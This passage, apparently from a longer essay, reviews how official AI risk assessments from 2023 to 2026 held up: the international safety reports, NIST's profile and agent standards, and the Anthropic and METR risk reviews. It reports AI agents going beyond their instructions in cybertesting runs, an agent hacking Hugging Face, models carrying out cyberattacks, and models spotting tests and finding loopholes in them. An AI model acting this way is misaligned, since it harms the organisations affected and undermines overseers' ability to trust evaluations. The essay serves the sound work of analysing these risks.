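He overestimated how much the loop would achieve by itself. Anyone could build an agent in the spring of 2023, but the models needed about two more years of work before agents were useful for much beyond short tasks. The older debate was about machines with superhuman abilities, for which a simple loop might well have been enough. Actual agents started out incompetent, so people had several years to discover prompt injection and accidental deletion while the damage was still small.

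The economic reasons held up well. Gwern had predicted that customers would prefer agents unless they were considerably worse than tools. In 2023 agents were considerably worse, and people soon lost interest in Auto-GPT. Agents spread first in programming, where having a person approve every step slows the work severely, and criminals also adopted them for their speed. Competition between companies probably sped up adoption too. But the prediction came true only in part, because people kept using chatbots to answer questions. In 2026, searching for information was still the most common use of chatbots among Americans, and most people told pollsters they wanted a human to make the final decision on anything important.

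Gwern's claim that acting would make systems more intelligent also has some support, at least as it applies to using outside resources. Agents improved when they could run their own code, see the result and try again.

Karnofsky expected people to connect software to the world only once they were very confident it was safe, but this turned out to be wrong for language models. OpenAI knew about prompt injection when it announced plugins, and volunteers gave Auto-GPT access to their computers within days of its release. In his defence, Karnofsky was writing about far more capable machines, and in 2023 it was reasonable to think that GPT-4 was too weak to do great harm. But as the models became stronger, people gave them more access.

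All sides of the old debate missed how little people would resist connecting AI to the outside world. Theorists had imagined operators guarding a sealed machine, and had worked out how it might bribe, trick or blackmail them into releasing it. Instead, companies sold the connections as features, and users typed in their own passwords. The nearest thing to an escape so far may be the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which already had tools that people had given it.

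The debate had also concentrated on the goals an AI might have, but these hardly mattered in the three incidents above. Lemkin's agent had more access than its task required, the spies lied to their agent, and the thieves at Binance found an agent that already had inside access.

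## The International AI Safety Report and US guidance

Governments asked for official assessments of AI risk before AI agents could do much. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they agreed to support a shared scientific report on the most capable AI systems. The same week, President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurements and technical guidance, to write guidance on generative AI. Both projects produced descriptions of what AI could and couldn't do at the time, so we can compare them with later versions and with later events.

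### Loss of control in three editions

Yoshua Bengio, who later proposed Scientist AI, chaired the international project. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026.

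All three discuss loss of control. In 2024 the experts described it as a future where people could not restrain advanced AI agents that were visibly causing harm. They were therefore already considering AI systems that act, when most people knew language models only as chatbots.

| Edition | Agents | Loss of control from current systems | Signs of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Under development, with "very limited" abilities | No significant risk | Experts disagreed about future systems |
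| January 2025 | A direction in which many companies were investing | Broad consensus that systems lacked the necessary capabilities | Modest growth in those capabilities since May |
| February 2026 | In use, with unsettled questions about who is liable for harm | Systems still lacked the capabilities | Better at working autonomously, and more often able to tell a test from real use |

The consensus of January 2025 remained in the next edition. According to miclchen's summary of the 2026 findings in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, current systems couldn't cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They had also become more likely to find loopholes in tests.

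That last change weakens the evidence for the verdict. The 2026 edition separates the capabilities that loss of control would require, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, from a propensity to use them in ways that would cause it. In 2023, anyone who watched Auto-GPT could see that it lacked these capabilities. Checking whether stronger models have them takes careful tests, and some models may behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail scenario.

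Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real situations. If it can't recognise tests, the chance that 500 test runs show no misbehaviour is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so a clean result would be strong evidence of safety. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only one run in 1,000. The chance of a clean result is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so a clean result would be very weak evidence of safety.

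The claim that current systems lacked the capabilities still looks right for the date of each edition, and no AI system has since escaped human control for good. But the 2026 edition defines loss of control narrowly, as cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. An agent that breaks into a company's network and is then switched off doesn't count. The reports' finding therefore didn't imply that agents would stay within bounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes British government tests in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

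On whether future systems could cause loss of control, the experts disagreed in every edition. That question isn't yet testable.

### A note added before publication

The first full edition was partly out of date by the time it was published. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early results from its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought was out of reach. He told readers of the risk assessments to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote them.

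Bengio also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 would do on open-ended work. His caution was sensible, since the results came from tests with checkable answers. The results still mattered for agents, which were improving through training on the same kind of problem.

His team responded by releasing two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, because it thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The first covered capabilities and reported large gains in mathematics and programming, along with early evidence that some models could recognise when researchers were testing them. The second covered safeguards.

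Bengio also helped write the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference in April 2025. It sorts safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release. The third area makes more sense for a system that keeps acting, because people need to notice what it is doing and be able to stop it. A company that thought of its model as a source of answers might consider its safety work finished once it had filtered out the harmful ones.

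### NIST's twelve risks

Biden's order defined generative AI as models that imitate the characteristics of their input data "in order to generate derived synthetic content". NIST adopted this definition, and so treated generative AI as a machine that makes content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, lists twelve risks, which the table sorts by whether the harm comes mainly from what a system produces or from what it does.

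| Source of harm | Risks |
|---|---|
| Mainly content (9) | Information about weapons; confident falsehoods; dangerous or hateful content; loss of privacy; bias and sameness; unhealthy reliance on AI or attachment to it; misinformation and disinformation; copying of protected work; obscene or abusive images |
| Partly action (1) | Information security |
| Neither (2) | Environmental damage; badly vetted data and components from other suppliers |

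Some of these could be classified differently. Bias, for instance, does harm through an agent's decisions as well as through a reader's. But the overall balance is clear, and it is close to that of the list Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021.

The exception is information security, where NIST warned that AI could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses automatically, and that AI systems were themselves open to attack. It described prompt injection and noted that researchers had already shown it could steal confidential data or run malicious code remotely. So NIST had identified one of the main dangers of agents by July 2024, although it treated the danger as a computer security problem.

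The profile leaves out loss of control, though NIST knew about the subject. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the twelve risks into three categories taken partly from the interim international report, published two months earlier. That report includes loss of control among the risks from malfunction, while NIST's version of the category contains falsehoods, bias and other familiar problems.

NIST explained the omission by saying that it considered only risks with existing empirical evidence and excluded speculative risks from more advanced systems. This rule suits an organisation deciding what to check this year, but it fits less well with NIST's own definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 million a year, but NIST's rule would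 exclude the first if nobody had yet seen anything like it. A year later, the EU's Code of Practice did include loss of control.

The working group that advised NIST also had a narrow remit, covering governance, testing before release, the disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracking where a piece of content came from). Provenance is relevant to harms such as fake photographs, but hardly relevant to harms such as a deleted database.

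Most of the profile was accurate for the systems of July 2024, and some of it was early. NIST listed "emotional entanglement" with AI as a possible source of psychological harm nine months before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

The weakest passage in NIST's guidance concerns biological weapons. NIST inferred from studies by OpenAI and RAND that the best models of the time did "not substantially increase" the likelihood of an attack. The studies were too small to support this conclusion, even at the time. NIST did limit the conclusion to the models of that period, and it recommended watching whether AI systems gained access to relevant data and tools.

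### Standards for agents

In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme for agents "capable of autonomous actions" (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) quotes a description of agents that work for hours, write code, manage email and shop. The programme has three parts: taking part in international standards bodies, developing open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents.

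Identity is rarely an issue with a chatbot, because the person who reads the answer also logs in and acts on it. Suppose an office manager's agent logs in to a furniture supplier with her password and orders 400 chairs instead of 4. The supplier's records show only that she ordered them. If the agent had its own credentials, tied to her account and limited to $1,000, the supplier's system could refuse the order. If an order still went wrong, the records would show which agent placed it and on whose behalf. The same arrangement would limit what a thief could do with an agent's stolen credentials.

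NIST began the work by asking for public comments. According to the law firm Pillsbury, comments on securing agents were due by 9 March 2026, and comments on a paper about identity were due by 2 April.

By then the profile was about 18 months old, and coding agents had been on sale for roughly a year. The habit of seeing AI as a source of content may have contributed to the delay, but politics explains it at least as well. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that June his administration turned the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up under Biden, into CAISI. Unlike the international report, the new programme aims to make agents secure enough for people to adopt them widely, and none of its three parts is about loss of control.

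### How long the documents took

An assessment describes systems that existed before its publication, and people go on using it afterwards. METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much can change in between. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, then over t months it grows by a factor of

g = 2^(t/7)

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the dates of Biden's order and the profile, which are 270 days apart. For the two full editions of the international report, the intervals in the table start from the publication of the previous version.

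| Document | Period | Months | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim international report | November 2023 to May 2024 | 6 | 1.8 times |
| NIST's profile | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 | 2.4 times |
| First full edition | May 2024 to January 2025 | 8 | 2.2 times |
| Second edition | January 2025 to February 2026 | 12 | 3.3 times |

These figures overstate how outdated a document was when it was published, because writers can add new evidence as they go. They are more useful for showing how outdated a document becomes before it is replaced. Over the 18 months before NIST began its public work on agents, the same rate gives a factor of about six.

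"Agents have very limited abilities" was true in May 2024, but growth of this kind had made it outdated by 2026, and a company that still relied on it to decide what an agent could safely access would have been misusing it. NIST's remark about biological attacks went further than the evidence from the start. More frequent publication would have helped with the first problem but not the second.

### The judgment in late 2026

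More recent assessments cover particular companies' models and come out faster. METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider pilot that examined agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

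In an outside review in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but rejected the company's argument. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research without fully automating it.

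On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated a key field. A company can't use that second kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model, because it takes months of use to accumulate.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models with access to important systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the rating rose from "very low" in February to "low", and that the company attributed the change to recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests.

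Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. Three of them carry much of the weight:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- It is very unlikely that they have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has found.
- If they did, Anthropic's protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

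The third claim is modest, so the argument depends heavily on the other two. One simplified way to see how they fit together is

p = a × b × c

where a is the probability that a model could do the harm undetected, b is the probability that it would try if it could, and c is the probability that the protections would then fail. With invented values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, the risk is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If a later model is much more capable and a rises to 0.5, the risk becomes 0.015, which is fifty times higher, even though the model's training and the company's protections are no worse.

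In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to say its models posed a low risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

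The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers wrote that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change before publication.

On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much greater access to private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had set that threshold at twice the pace that AI progress had before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic had judged that its models were still below the threshold, but with less confidence than before.

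The verdict of late 2026 is thus close to that of May 2024, and the main reason is still that the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by themselves. In 2024, anyone who gave an agent a long task could see its weakness. By 2026, a specialist evaluator could offer only a best guess about the models' capabilities, and it doubted that the company's methods would reveal a change.

The guess also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month lag now seemed long. METR's first review of the report came out 97 days after that cut-off, and within a few weeks Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which neither review covers.
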